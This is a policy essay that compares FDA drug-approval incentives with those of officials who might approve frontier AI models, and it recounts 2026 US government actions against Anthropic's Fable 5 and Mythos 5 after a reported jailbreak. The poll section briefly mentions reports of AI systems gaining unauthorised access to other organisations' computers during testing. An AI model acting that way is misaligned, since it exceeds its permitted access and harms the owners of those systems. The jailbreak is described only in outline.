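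In *Groups, the Media, Agency Waiting Costs, and FDA Drug Approval* (2002), Carpenter analysed 450 drugs that the FDA reviewed between 1977 and 2000. Reviews were shorter when the richest organisation representing patients with the disease had more money, and when the disease received more media coverage. This may be partly for medical reasons, since patients may organise around the diseases for which a new drug would do most good. But the link between the wealth of patient groups and the speed of review is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody sees the victims of delay, and suggests that some victims are much more visible than others.

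The COVID-19 pandemic is an extreme case, because almost everyone was waiting for the same product. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan estimates that the accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had unprecedented net benefits. Regulators could evidently move quickly when the whole country could see the harm that delay would do.

Experience abroad can also show whether a regulator's refusal was a mistake. Americans know that Kelsey was right about thalidomide because other governments let companies sell it. Critics could measure the American delay in approving new drugs only because Britain had approved many of them earlier. An AI official who refuses a model may face a similar comparison if a foreign developer soon releases an equivalent. The refusal will look foolish if the foreign model causes no serious harm, but the official may be honored if it does.

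### When the harm stays hidden

The first premise also has exceptions. Schmidt told the senators about diethylstilbestrol (DES), a hormone that doctors widely gave to pregnant women in the 1940s and 1950s to prevent miscarriage. It did not work, and in 1971 Arthur Herbst showed that daughters of women who had taken it had a markedly higher rate of vaginal cancer, which appeared 15 to 20 years after treatment.

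Schmidt used the case to defend the rule that companies must prove their drugs work. The case also shows that an official can make a terrible mistake and retire before anyone notices. An official who expects this will fear a false approval less than the formula suggests, because *A* depends on whether the harm is discovered in time to damage the official's career.

More often, the harm appears soon after approval. In his testimony, Schmidt called the first year or two on the market the most critical period for a drug, because many more patients take it than did in the trials. The swine flu vaccine of 1976 is the critics' favourite example. Soon after Americans began to receive it, some developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, which causes temporary paralysis, and journalists and members of Congress criticised the officials responsible.

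Harm from AI models might resemble either case. Officials would be blamed within days for approving a model that failed in public. But if a criminal used a model to plan an attack, investigators might never learn which model it was, or whether the criminal could have managed without it.

### Do officials act on the fear?

The best-known story about an official who refused to approve a drug for fear of blame comes from Henry Miller, a doctor who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. His team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. By Miller's account, which Klein and Tabarrok quote, his supervisor agreed that the drug was safe and effective but refused to sign because such a fast approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

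The story is a clear example of anticipatory blame avoidance, because the supervisor did not doubt the evidence and worried only about appearances. But it is Miller's own recollection, and he became a prominent critic of the agency. The damage was small in this case, because the FDA approved the insulin about five months after receiving the application. Miller insists that the attitude was typical, and Gulfo, Briggeman and Roberts (2016), in *The Proper Role of the FDA for the 21st Century*, also argue that fear of blame has made the agency too restrictive. Anecdotes are not enough to establish how often fear of blame affects the agency's decisions.

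Testimony at the same 1974 Senate hearing points the other way. Senator Edward Kennedy had subpoenaed eleven current and former FDA employees, most of them medical officers who reviewed drugs. According to his summary of their evidence, superiors had questioned their judgement when they opposed a drug but never, to their knowledge, when they recommended one. The agency had then moved all of them out of their areas of expertise. Schmidt promised to investigate, and argued that a decision naturally attracts more questions when colleagues disagree with it.

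Richard Crout, who ran the FDA's drugs bureau, insisted that the bureau now handled approvals and refusals identically. In the 1960s, by contrast, the commissioner had to sign approvals, while a medical officer or division director could sign a refusal, and many companies appealed to the commissioner. Refusals were also more work for the staff, because a refusal letter had to list the application's deficiencies and could face a legal challenge. Crout offered fear of blame as proof of the agency's good faith, saying that no responsible manager wanted his name attached to "some future drug disaster".

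If the eleven witnesses were right, reviewers and managers in the same agency had different incentives. Crout feared a headline about a bad drug, while a reviewer who opposed a drug feared Crout, or at least a transfer to a job with no work. So *A* and *R* can differ between officials in the same agency, and the third premise overlooks the blame that officials receive from their superiors.

Carpenter explains the FDA's caution differently. In *Reputation and Power* (2010), he argues that the agency's authority depends on what audiences including doctors, scientists, companies, patients and legislators believe about its competence. Withdrawing an approved drug is embarrassing because it amounts to a public admission of error, but the FDA can reverse a refusal with much less embarrassment when new data arrive. Officials therefore have a reason to wait even if they have no personal blame to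 fear. But waiting can also damage the agency's reputation once patients and doctors begin to see it as an obstacle.

This theory fits the uneven record better than the simple argument does. An agency that guards its reputation will hurry when an important audience demands speed and take its time when nobody is watching. The simple argument predicts caution everywhere, which makes AIDS drugs an exception. Both theories predict caution for a drug that no patient group has heard of.

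The FDA can remove an approved drug from the market, which, as Carpenter and Ezell note, makes the approval reversible at least in fact. A company that runs an AI model on its own computers can likewise switch it off, but it cannot recall openly released weights. An official who cared about the agency's reputation would therefore have much more reason to delay an open release.

### Too strict for some diseases, too lax for others

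None of this shows that the FDA actually refuses too much. For that, one has to compare its standard with the standard that would be best for patients. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) made the comparison in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*

Isakov and colleagues started from a convention in drug trials that gives a treatment with no effect at most a 2.5% chance of passing. Lowering this limit protects patients from useless drugs that may have side effects, but it also makes a trial of a given size more likely to miss a drug that works. They estimated the harm from each mistake using data on how much death and disability different diseases cause, then calculated the limit that would minimise the total expected harm for 25 lethal diseases.

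For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, the best limit was between about 24% and 28%, roughly ten times the conventional limit. For prostate cancer, which is usually less deadly, it was between 1.2% and 1.5%. By this measure, the conventional limit is far too strict for pancreatic cancer and somewhat too lax for prostate cancer.

The result looks more like the effect of applying one rule to very different problems than of a general fear of blame, which should make the standard too strict for both diseases. The pancreatic cancer figure still supports the critics, because it suggests that desperate patients would accept much weaker evidence than the convention requires. Fear of blame may also help explain why the convention survives, since a uniform rule is easy to defend at a hearing. In practice the FDA is more flexible, often accepting weaker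 evidence for deadly diseases and considering the votes of outside advisers.

The 2.5% is the chance that a useless drug will pass its trial, whereas *p* is the chance that a particular product is harmful, given all the evidence the official has seen. Repeating the exercise for frontier models would require estimates of both the harm and the benefit, and hardly anyone has either. It is easier to apply the general lesson that a single risk threshold for every model would be too strict for some and too lax for others, even if the officials who set it weren't thinking about blame.

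Pressure on the FDA has also changed over time. A 2008 opinion piece in The Washington Times complained that members of Congress, who had once criticized the agency for slow reviews, now attacked it for reviewing drugs too quickly. After the reforms of the 1990s, some FDA doctors said that the agency's standards had slipped (Lurie and Wolfe, *FDA Medical Officers Report Lower Standards Permit Dangerous Drug Approvals*). Evidence from the 1970s may therefore be a poor guide to what an FDA official fears today, let alone what an official who approves AI models would fear.

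### The FDA's leaders in 2025 and 2026

Klein and Tabarrok argued that officials face little criticism for refusing to approve a drug. Recent changes in the FDA's leadership make that hard to believe, at least for the agency's leaders.

In July 2025 Vinay Prasad resigned as head of the FDA centre that reviews vaccines and gene therapies, after less than three months in the job. Several patients had died after receiving Sarepta's gene therapies, and the FDA had pressed the company to stop shipping its treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Some patients' families objected, and conservative commentators attacked Prasad personally. He returned about two weeks later. His predecessor, Peter Marks, had left that spring in a dispute over vaccines with the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., so complaints about refusals do not explain both departures.

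The more important case is Marty Makary, who resigned as FDA commissioner on May 12, 2026, after 13 months. According to Axios' *Makary's exit creates new uncertainty at FDA* (2026), administration officials had criticised him for not accommodating some of the president's priorities. Healthcare investors had also complained about unpredictable decisions to reject promising drugs. The New York Times' *F.D.A. Commissioner Marty Makary Resigns After Weeks of Pressure* (2026) reported that while Makary defended the rejections on television, biotech leaders and investors took their grievances to the White House and the health secretary's office. They did so even though drug companies were once thought to keep quiet for fear of the regulator.

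The rejected drugs alone probably would not have forced Makary out. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he had seemed likely to survive the controversy over treatments for rare diseases until other groups added their complaints. Anti-abortion groups accused him of dragging out a review of the abortion pill mifepristone, which they wanted the agency to restrict. Vaping companies, by contrast, complained that the agency was too strict. President Trump agreed to a plan to fire Makary after scolding him for not approving fruit-flavoured vapes, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Genetic Literacy Project's *‘He seems fine’* (2026).

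So people blamed Makary for refusing drugs, for refusing vapes and for being too slow to restrict a pill already on the market. The complaint about vapes seems to have been the most closely connected to the decision to remove him. But fruit-flavoured vapes are an awkward example for the critics' argument, because society may well be better off without them, and pressure to approve a product isn't evidence that refusing it was a mistake.

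Makary later accused the White House of giving in to industry lobbyists (Raw Story, *Ex-Trump health official breaks from admin to go public with corruption claims*, 2026). He has an obvious interest in that version, but it fits the earlier reporting. In October the agency announced a new plan for reviewing rare-disease drugs. *FDA ‘reset’ continues with new plan for reviewing rare disease drugs* (Jensen, 2026) quotes an analyst who thought the plan might leave investors with less of a "guessing game". The complaints may therefore have helped to change the agency's policy as well as its commissioner.

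The FDA has not had a permanent head since. The White House withdrew its nominee, Heidi Overton, in November because support among Senate Republicans was wavering, according to Scripps News' *White House pulls FDA nominee Heidi Overton after wavering support* (2026). *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reported that Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, then resigned effective December 4 and Sara Brenner replaced him. Neither event can easily be read as a judgment on the FDA's refusals of drugs.

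Makary's critics had access to the president, who could dismiss him. A career reviewer is less exposed to that kind of pressure. *R* may still be small for the reviewer, as the critics say, but it can be large enough to end a commissioner's career. An agency may then have cautious reviewers and a leader who wants to move quickly, and its decisions will depend on which of them makes the final decision.

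## Why officials might approve too readily

The biotech leaders and investors who complained about Makary knew the rejected drugs well and had a stake in them. People in that position have every reason to publicise a mistaken refusal but none to publicise a mistaken approval. Leaver (2007), in *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, showed how such one-sided complaints can make a well-meaning official too lenient. The phrase "minimal squawk" comes from Hilton, who suggested in 1972 that regulators pacify firms in the hope of a job in the industry. Leaver's officials want to do good work and want others to think they do, whether or not they want a job in the industry. She mentions a British health service manager who, after nearly 20 years, had no intention of making a mistake that somebody could criticise.

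### How one-sided complaints produce leniency

Leaver's main example is a regulator who decides whether to seek a cut in an electricity company's prices. Her model works as follows:

1. The company's costs are either low or high, with equal probability, and only the company knows which. A price cut is the right decision if costs are low and the wrong one if they are high.
2. The company announces that it will reveal the truth after a tough decision and stay silent after a generous one. It always prefers generosity.
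3. The regulator sees imperfect evidence about the costs. Able regulators see more accurate evidence than weak ones. Regulators know how able they are, but nobody else does.
4. The regulator is either tough (seeks the cut) or generous (leaves prices alone).
5. An evaluator, who might be a future employer or a professional peer, sees the decision and anything the company reveals, and judges how likely it is that the regulator is able.

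Suppose able regulators judge costs correctly 90% of the time and weak ones 60% of the time, and that the two types are equally common. These numbers are invented, but the calculation follows Leaver's formulas. If all regulators act on their evidence, the evaluator learns nothing from a generous decision and still sees a 50% chance that the regulator is able. That chance rises to 60% after a tough decision that turns out right and falls to 20% after one that turns out wrong.

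When a weak regulator's evidence favours toughness, there is a 60% chance that toughness is right. Being tough would leave the evaluator's estimate of the probability that the regulator is able at 44% on average, while being generous would leave it at 50% for certain. For an able regulator, the average after being tough is 56%, so toughness tends to improve their reputation. If weak regulators care enough about their reputation, they will sometimes be generous when they believe they should be tough.

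Weak regulators can't be lenient every time. If they were never tough, a tough decision would prove that a regulator was able, so weak regulators would want to make tough decisions too. They therefore act on evidence for toughness in some cases and ignore it in others. In this example, a weak regulator who cared about almost nothing but reputation would still be tough about 87% of the time when the evidence called for it. The bias is larger when the gap in ability is wider. If the able regulator is 99% accurate and the weak one 51%, the figure falls to about 57%.

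In the same model, weak regulators would be too tough if the truth came out only after generous decisions. Critics of the FDA describe a similar situation, in which the public hears about bad approvals but not about bad refusals. If the truth came out after every decision, or after none, the model would have an equilibrium with no bias. The direction in which an official leans therefore depends on which mistakes are likely to become public.

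### The test on electricity prices

Leaver tested the idea on the state commissions that regulate private electricity companies in the United States. Commissioners serve fixed terms, and those with shorter terms will need another job sooner, so they should care more about their reputations and be more reluctant to open a formal price review that a company would dislike. The difference should be largest when costs are falling, because a review ought to lower prices then.

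The capture theory predicts the opposite. If companies buy favours from commissioners, longer terms should lead to fewer reviews, because the two sides have more time to build trust.

Leaver's data covered 99 companies in 39 states between 1982 and 1990. Moving from a five-year to a six-year term was associated with a rise of about six percentage points in the probability that a company faced a review in a given year. The rise was about 12 points for companies whose operating costs had fallen most and zero for those whose costs had risen most. This pattern fits her theory and contradicts the simple version of capture. The 2009 *American Economic Review* version of *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* reaches the same conclusion.

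Each additional year was also associated with lower household bills, by about 0.07 cents per kilowatt-hour. Leaver puts the saving at roughly $20 a year for the average household, which is probably too high. Her calculation assumes that a household uses about 30,800 kilowatt-hours a year, around three times what American homes typically use, so the saving may have been nearer $7.

One objection is that the extra reviews might have been companies' requests for higher prices, since the records often didn't show whether the company or the commission had started a review. But then longer terms should have gone with higher bills, and they didn't. Another objection is that commissioners with longer terms have more experience and may find reviews easier. Leaver can't rule this out, but she found that when states shortened their commissioners' terms, the share of companies under review dropped at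 once by about 20 percentage points, even though the commissioners were as experienced as before. She also accepts that some commissioners might have taken bribes if the companies hadn't found it easier to complain.

The study is good evidence that regulators can be too lenient without being corrupt, but weaker evidence about officials whose mistakes might kill people. An electricity price that is set too high costs each household a few dollars, and most households never find out. Leaver suggests that bank supervisors, whose mistakes can be much more serious, may be lenient for the same reason as electricity regulators, but she didn't test this.

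### Frontier developers as complainants

Frontier developers look even better placed to complain than electricity companies. There are only a few of them, so each has a lot to gain from its own complaint and doesn't have to wait for others to organise. They are rich, know more about their models than any agency does, and can easily get the attention of reporters and senior politicians. A developer that is refused approval can publish favourable test results and name the customers it has lost, but it has no reason to draw attention to the agency's mistake when an approval was too generous.

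The officials may also resemble Leaver's weak regulators, because tests of frontier models are unreliable and even a competent reviewer will often be unsure whether a refusal is right. Leaver warns in particular about mid-career professionals in short-term posts, who depend on their peers' respect and will soon want another job. An AI agency could hardly avoid hiring such people, since few others have the necessary skills.

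However, the analogy fails in several ways, and they don't all push in the same direction.

An electricity company knows its own costs, and in Leaver's model it can reveal the truth or keep quiet, but it can't lie. A developer doesn't know whether its model will turn out to be harmful, and it will probably insist that the model was safe whether or not the refusal was correct. If the audience can't tell which refusals were correct, correct ones will attract as much blame as mistaken ones, and able officials will have as much to fear as weak ones. This would push officials towards approval more strongly than in Leaver's model. If the audience learns to ignore developers' complaints, the push will be weaker.

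If an approved AI model shuts down a hospital network, the public will hear about it even if the developer says nothing. Being generous to the developer therefore doesn't hide the official's mistake, which removes the main reason for leniency in Leaver's model. That reason returns when the harm is slow or when nobody can establish which AI model caused it.

Other people complain too. Leaver expects the bias to shrink as more well-informed groups take an interest, and she suggests subsidising groups whose interests oppose the firm's. Safety groups already criticise releases they consider reckless, but they usually can't test a model before it is public, so the developer will know more than they do when the official decides. Rival developers have the expertise and might point out that an official approved a competitor's model on weak evidence, but they may keep quiet if they hope for the same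 treatment for their own models.

Officials have some reason to be cautious, because a mistaken approval is easier to expose than a mistaken refusal. Thousands of outsiders can look for flaws the agency missed in a released model, but almost nobody outside the developer can show that a refused model would have been safe. Leaver also proposes independent public audits that would publicise good decisions as well as mistakes. At an AI agency, these might protect an official whose refusal of a dangerous model would otherwise have drawn only complaints from the developer.

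Finally, officials hear complaints from their own colleagues. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* reported that economic and technology advisers worried about obstacles to deployment, while national security officials worried about a major AI-enabled cyberattack. Officials who report to the first group will fear different complaints than those who report to the second, even if they all read the same test results.

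### Blame for harm and blame for falling behind

Lost competitiveness differs from most harms of refusing approval because some of those it hurts are powerful. People also notice a developer's losses much sooner than a country's, if they notice the country's at all.

| | Blame for a harmful model | Blame for lost competitiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Do people see the loss? | Yes, if it is a dramatic attack or failure; often not if the harm is gradual | The developer sees lost sales; the public can hardly see a shrinking national lead |
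| Can they trace it to the decision? | Only if investigators can identify the model | Easily for one developer's sales; hardly at all for the whole country |
| Do they know what would have happened otherwise? | Critics will assume that a refusal would have prevented the harm, which may be wrong | Not until somebody releases a similar model |
| How soon does it appear? | Anything from hours to years | Within weeks for the developer; perhaps over years for the country |
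| Who complains? | Victims, reporters, legislators and safety groups | The developer, its investors and customers, and politicians who care about the race with China |

The public seems poorly informed about who is ahead. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports that, of 3,488 adults surveyed in June, 36% thought China was more advanced in developing AI, 12% thought the United States was, 18% thought they were about equal and 33% weren't sure. If so few people think America is ahead, an official is unlikely to face public anger for losing the lead. But the public might still blame an official for letting the country fall further behind, particularly if a politician told them to.

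On the first four points, the country's loss is like that of the invisible victims in the drug argument, but the developer's loss is not. The developer sees its loss at once and knows which decision caused it and whom to complain to. So most of the blame for lost competitiveness will probably come from a small number of people, but they may matter more to the official's career than the public does.

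This can reverse the bias in the drug-approval example, where blame for a false approval (*A*) was 100, blame for a false refusal (*R*) was 5 and society's threshold was 20%. If a developer's campaign raises *R* to 50, the threshold of an official who cares only about blame becomes

50 / (100 + 50) = 33%.

The official now wrongly approves models with a risk between 20% and 33%. For a model with a 25% risk, the expected blame is 25 for approval and 37.5 for refusal, so the official approves it. The expected loss to society is 25 from approval and 18.75 from refusal, so refusal is better for society. An official who gave equal weight to blame and to the public's losses would have a threshold of 75 / 275, or 27%, which is still too lax.

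The official is just as afraid of a harmful release as before, and *A* is still twice as large as *R*. But society loses four times as much from a false approval as from a false refusal, so the official becomes too lax once *R* exceeds 25, a quarter of *A*. The same agency might therefore be too lenient towards a famous developer and too strict towards a university laboratory whose complaints nobody would hear.

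### Four hypothetical cases

Suppose that an agency refuses an American model, and a month later a foreign company releases one that is just as capable. If the foreign model does no harm, the refusal will look like a mistake, as with drugs that other countries approve first. This prospect raises *R*, so an official who expects it will lean towards approval. A likely foreign release may also lower *A*, because if an approved model does harm, the official can say that somebody else would have released an equivalent anyway.

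Some of this leniency would be justified, because a refusal achieves less if the same harm will come from abroad. If the foreign model would bring four fifths of both the harm and the benefit regardless, society's stakes of 100 and 25 shrink to 20 and 5, and its threshold stays at 20%. But if the country also loses 10 in business and talent from a false refusal, the threshold rises to 15 / 35, or 43%, and the official with a threshold of 33% would now be too strict. Showing that fear of falling behind has distorted a decision therefore requires first estimating how much harm falling behind would do.

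In the second case, criminals carry out an attack with an open-weight model that no official approved. The reviewers can truthfully say that it wasn't their decision. Critics may instead blame whoever exempted such models from review, as the White House reportedly planned to do for some cheaper ones. This gives officials a reason to review few models, since they may have to answer for each one. Officials could also have contributed to the attack by refusing a well-guarded commercial model, if some of its would-be users switched to the open one, but few people would trace the attack back to that refusal.

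It is less clear how an official fares when an approved model does harm after a long review. The official can show that the agency took its time, and the supervisor in Henry Miller's insulin story evidently thought a quick approval would be harder to defend. But critics can ask how the agency missed the danger in six months of testing. The outcome probably depends on the records, because an official who overruled a tester's warning will look reckless, while one whose testers found nothing was unlucky. A nervous official might therefore prefer a long review with few difficult tests, which would delay the developer by six months and make nobody much safer. The official may also be blamed if the delay lets rivals catch up.

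The last case is a catastrophe so large that nobody is left to blame the official. *A* is then zero, so the official's threshold, *R* / (*A* + *R*), is 100% if a false refusal would bring any criticism (*R* above zero). An official who cared only about blame would approve the model even if it were almost certain to kill everyone, although society's threshold would be close to zero.

Real officials don't want to die, and most care about other people. But those motives are separate from blame avoidance, and making officials more accountable after the event wouldn't strengthen them. Blame could help only if it came earlier, after a near miss or when critics attacked an official for taking the risk. Such criticism is plausible. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national Quinnipiac University Poll of adults, found that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could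 threaten human survival.

### What the polls show

If ordinary Americans decided whom to blame, officials would have little reason to approve models too readily. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll that Lange (2026) reported in *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies hadn't gone far enough to prevent serious harm. When the poll asked adults which of two priorities was more important, 73% chose safe and responsible development and 23% chose keeping the United States ahead of other countries, according to International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026). Fifty-five percent said that slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

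Other polls that September gave similar results. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults, 64% thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

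The AP-NORC question let people call both goals important, so the answers are weak evidence of which goal they would give up. In April 2026, Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters about the trade-off directly. Swartz, in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that most preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. But in an earlier Change Research survey, most voters also wanted the United States to keep its lead.

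People's answers can change when a question mentions a trade-off. Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) reported that support for international cooperation on AI fell from 47% to 34% if it meant the United States would have to cede control. Views also differ by party. In Pew Research Center's June survey, 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats, including people who lean towards each party, considered American leadership in AI extremely or very important. An official in a Republican administration may therefore hear more about lost competitiveness than the national average would suggest.

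Polls about approving AI systems tend to leave out the uncertainty officials would face. In June 2026, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) asked 1,690 adults whether the federal government should have the authority to block the release of an AI system "found to pose a risk", and 80% said yes. An official would have to decide before knowing whether the finding was right. When the same survey asked who should generally have the final say in safety disputes, 49% chose the government, 16% chose the companies, and 35% weren't sure. *AI Safety Toplines* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the advocacy group Demand Progress, found that 76% said companies should have to prove their systems safe before releasing them. Neither poll asked how people would feel about an agency that blocked a system by mistake.

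There is much less polling on whom people would hold responsible. The closest example comes from Britain. After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked who bore the most responsibility for such incidents. Most respondents (56%) chose the company that built and deployed the system, while 14% chose individual researchers or engineers, 8% chose government or regulators, and 7% chose the company whose computers the AI had entered. Another 14% didn't know.

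The 8% may understate the blame an official would face for a false approval, because these incidents happened during a company's own tests and no official had approved a release. Formal approval would give people a government decision to criticise. It might also let the developer share the blame by pointing out that the government had cleared its model.

An official who approves a model is roughly comparable to a platform that carries harmful content made by somebody else. Verasight's *Few Americans think platforms are responsible for AI content* reports a survey in which 1,000 adults ranked four parties by responsibility for harmful political content generated by AI. Only 12% ranked the platform first, but 32% ranked it second. People may likewise blame an approving official less than the developer but still blame the official a good deal. But platforms don't usually inspect each post in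 advance, so an official who had reviewed the model would have less of an excuse.

All these polls are about policies or types of organisation, but after an event people blame a particular person or agency. Someone who puts safety first might forgive a careful official who approved a model that did harm, but be furious with one whose refusal forced a local employer to close. Blame also depends on details that a survey taken before the event can't include, such as an ignored warning or a foreign model that turned out to be harmless.

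An experiment could give researchers a better, though still rough, idea of how *A* compares with *R*, at least among the public. They could show each respondent one version of a news story about a named official, varying whether the official approved or refused the model and what happened next, and then ask whether the official should lose the job. They could then compare the answers for a harmful approval with those for a refusal that helped a rival.

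An official's career may depend on very few people rather than on public opinion. In October, most voters thought Trump's administration and Congress weren't taking the risks of AI seriously enough, according to Political Wire's *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (2026). In November, 56% of registered voters disapproved of Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence*, but he still favoured limited regulation. An official who works for him and refuses to approve a model could have most of the country's support and still be in trouble with their superiors.

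## What officials have done when AI releases were theirs to decide

The Trump administration took two AI models away from the public in June 2026 and held back a third, even though the president dislikes regulation. It changed direction three times in about nine weeks.

| Date in 2026 | What the administration did | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| May 4 | Newspapers report that it may review models before release | Towards restriction |
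| May 21 | Trump calls off the signing of an order on voluntary testing | Towards release |
| June 2 | Trump signs a milder version that disclaims any licensing | Mixed |
| June 12 | The Commerce Department puts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Towards restriction |
| June 25 | Reports emerge that the White House has asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | Towards restriction |
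| June 26–30 | The Commerce Department relaxes the controls on Anthropic, then lifts them | Towards release |
| July 7–8 | OpenAI gets a green light for GPT-5.6, which the White House denies giving | Towards release |
| Early August | The administration finishes its testing framework but doesn't publish it | Unclear |

Fear of blame could explain several of these moves, but so could other motives. Officials may have believed that a model was dangerous. They may have wanted to punish Anthropic, which was fighting the Pentagon in court, or to gain control over AI companies. Or they may have given in to industry pressure.

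### The fear of a cyberattack

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company declined to release it publicly and gave a preview to about 50 companies. Until then, the administration had mostly scoffed at AI safety. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute in 2025, he said that its standards would no longer limit innovators, as Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* recalls. By early May 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to let 120 companies use Mythos. Google, Microsoft and xAI had also agreed to give the renamed unit early access to their models. (This is the unit now called CAISSI.)

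The most direct report of a blame-avoidance motive comes from this period. On May 4, The New York Times reported that officials wanted to avoid the political fallout from a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack, according to AFP's *White House weighs vetting AI models before public release* (2026). But the newspaper was paraphrasing unnamed sources, and it also reported a second motive, as officials wondered whether such models could help the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. A White House official dismissed talk of an order as speculation.

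Real concern about security could also explain this step. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) notes that major companies with early access to Mythos had warned that it could undermine critical infrastructure. One source told Axios that the White House's cyber office had begun work on a security framework for the government's own AI before Mythos appeared, so the headlines about Mythos can't explain all of the concern. Retaliation is a poor explanation, because the proposed reviews would have covered every leading developer.

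The officials shaping AI policy had also changed. David Sacks, who had championed deregulation as the White House's AI czar, left that post in March. Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told associates that they would be more active in AI policy. As chief of staff, Wiles had to worry about political fallout, whatever her views on AI.

### The cancelled signing

On May 21 Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity in front of technology executives. The White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some of the executives were already flying to Washington. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), Trump had spoken with Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta since the previous evening. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he "didn't want to do anything to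 get in the way of that lead".

Industry pressure best explains this step. According to a Politico story cited by Fortune (2026), Sacks had warned Trump that voluntary vetting would become licensing in practice and slow development. Trump may have feared blame for lost competitiveness, but he may also have needed little persuading, since a source told Axios that he "just hates regulation". Security concerns are a poor explanation, because nobody has suggested that Mythos had become less dangerous since the start of May.

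The order could hardly have ended America's lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) point out in *AI Governance by Phone Call* that the leaked draft made testing voluntary and already contained the clause disclaiming any licensing requirement. They accept that the draft's 90-day testing window had a real drawback, because a developer that took part would release its model later than one that didn't. Critics also doubted that the government's testers could keep up, because developers had recently released six models in three months.

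Trump could expect criticism whichever way he decided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from his own movement had urged him to make testing mandatory. But the people who could reach him by phone that morning got their way. This supports the suspicion that a few well-placed complainants influence a release decision more than many worried voters do.

On June 2, Trump signed a revised order that cut the testing window from 90 days to 30 and kept the disclaimer. The disclaimer helps officials avoid blame, because they can say that a release was the company's own choice. But the administration disliked licensing and probably needed a new law to impose it, so it had reason to include the disclaimer anyway. The order also spreads the work widely. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security design the framework, in consultation with the chief of staff,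 the science adviser and the Commerce Department, while the director of the National Security Agency decides which models it covers. That makes it hard to know whom to blame, although they all have reason to be involved, because hacking concerns them.

### Fable's three days in public

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the two share an underlying model, but Fable has much stronger safeguards against misuse for hacking.

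On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials spent hours on Friday, June 12, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government then called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without describing the threat. A formal letter followed at about 5:20 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

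The letter used a power meant for exports to require Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to either model (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic says the government explicitly approved Fable, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A source close to the company had earlier told Axios only that officials knew the launch date and didn't object. A Financial Times report in The Irish Times, *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), supports Anthropic's account, citing people who said that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested the model and approved its launch. If they were right, the department cleared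 the model and forced it off the market within about a week. Its officials would then have had a particular reason for alarm, because any attack that used Fable would have followed their own approval.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. The administration says Anthropic knew that a jailbreak was possible, released the model anyway and then refused to deal with the problem. Fortune (2026) reports that Sacks, who was still advising Trump, wrote that the administration acted, reluctantly, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, would neither fix nor withdraw Fable. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reported a similar account from a senior official. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, another official told Politico that they had begged the company for hours and that "our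 hands were tied".

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published that day, called the affair a misunderstanding. It said the government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. A source close to the company denied that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could reproduce the only attack demonstration in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic shared the report, also thought the government's response was out of proportion.

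### Explanations for the June 12 controls

Amazon's warning immediately increased the blame officials could expect for a false approval (*A*), whatever the true risk. If criminals had used Fable to attack a hospital the next week, reporters would have discovered that the head of Amazon had raised concerns with Bessent. Some officials had also vouched for Anthropic. One complained to Axios that "some of us" had wanted to give the company a chance, and that other people were now questioning this. People say "our hands were tied" when they want others to believe they had no choice.

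However, the warning was also evidence of danger, so the timing of the decision can't separate fear of blame from sincere caution.

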